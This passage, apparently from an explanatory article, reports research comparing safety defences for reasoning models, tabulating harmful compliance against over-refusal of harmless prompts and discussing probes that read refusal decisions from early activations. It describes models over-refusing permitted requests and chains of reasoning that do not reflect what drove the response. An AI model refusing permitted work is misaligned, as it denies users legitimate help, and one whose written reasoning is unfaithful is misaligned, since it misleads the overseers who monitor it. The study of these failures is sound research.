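Ri and colleagues retested RAPO and several other defences on their own four models. ThinkSafe has a model write its own safety reasoning, with a nudge towards refusal on harmful prompts, filters out unsafe results, and fine-tunes the model on the rest. SafePath, in the version they tested, involves no training. It inserts the words "Let's think about safety first" at the start of the reasoning. Each cell shows harmful compliance, then over-refusal, in per cent:

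| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| SafePath | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |
| RAPO | 34.7 / 35.0 | 55.4 / 53.4 | 44.0 / 67.5 |

None of the three defences lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal on any of these models. ThinkSafe cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance by 56 points but raised its over-refusal by almost 39 points. The average of the two errors fell from 46.5% to 37.8%, but a model that initially refuses almost nothing can lower this average simply by refusing more often. On GPT-OSS-20B, the average barely changed, from 35.7% to 35.6%.

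RAPO made both errors worse on Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Wei and colleagues designed it for the format of Qwen models' reasoning, and Ri and colleagues had to adapt it for these two models, which may have contributed to the poor results. The harmless prompts in the retest were also deliberately difficult, so every method would over-refuse less in everyday use.

SafePath is the closest method in this comparison to a one-line principle. On Olmo-3-7B-Think, its fixed phrase cut harmful compliance from 70.6% to 30.7% but raised over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, reached 39.2% harmful compliance and 49.8% over-refusal on the same model. At least in this case, a few words changed refusals as much as training on full chains did. But because the phrase is the same for every request, it doesn't help the model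 distinguish the poisoner from the owner.

The phrase also reduced deliberation in Olmo's reasoning. Changes of direction that significantly affected the response fell from 0.19 to 0.03 per chain. ThinkSafe and another method that trains models on their own reasoning also reduced these changes. Methods that use reasoning from other models mostly preserved them, but could do serious damage in other ways. STAR-1 raised GPT-OSS-20B's harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered its over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%, apparently overriding much of the caution OpenAI had trained into it.

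### What the early decision leaves open

Ri and colleagues' evidence is stronger against the idea that today's open models usually deliberate about safety as they write than against deliberative alignment as a training method. Fine-tuning on reasoning about rules changes the same weights that process the prompt, so a model may learn to recognise a poisoning emergency before it starts writing. A probe would then find an early decision, even though the reasoning in the training data had improved it.

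The results for ThinkSafe are consistent with this. After training, a probe could still predict the outcome from the first token about as well as before, yet Qwen3-8B refused far more often. The training must therefore have changed which requests the early activations marked for refusal, and the newly marked requests included harmless ones. If better training could make this early decision more accurate, the model might benefit with little or no written reasoning at run time. To test this directly, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same rule-based responses, one with the reasoning and one without, and compare how often each copy refuses harmless requests and complies with harmful ones.

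An early decision is also appropriate for easy requests, since a model doesn't need long reasoning to decline an openly malicious one. Ri and colleagues cite two 2026 papers on ordinary reasoning problems, by Siddharth Boppana and others and by Kyle Cox and others, which found that the answers to easier questions can often be read from a model's early activations. The effect was much weaker for harder questions. Ri and colleagues did choose difficult harmful prompts, because models rarely fail the standard ones. Their four models complied with 3% to 12% of the requests in AdvBench, an older benchmark, and with 23% to 86% of those in the larger of their two harmful sets. But prompts that are hard to refuse may not take many steps of reasoning to judge.

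The experiments are also limited by model size, since the four main models have between 7 and about 20 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models. A related signal appeared in five other models, including Qwen3-32B, so it is not confined to the smallest ones. Ri and colleagues also cite research suggesting that scale alone does not fix safety failures. Still, OpenAI's results for o1 and o3 come from larger models with much more safety training, and the open-model experiments do not contradict them.

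People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning need that reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the response. Reasoning can influence a response without being faithful, as when an arbitrary choice of opening words determines a refusal and the rest of the chain then justifies it. Sensible reasoning can also have no influence. In most of the changes of direction that Ri and colleagues tested, the response would have been the same without the change, yet a reader who saw a model raise a concern, answer it and then comply would probably assume that the answer had led it to comply.
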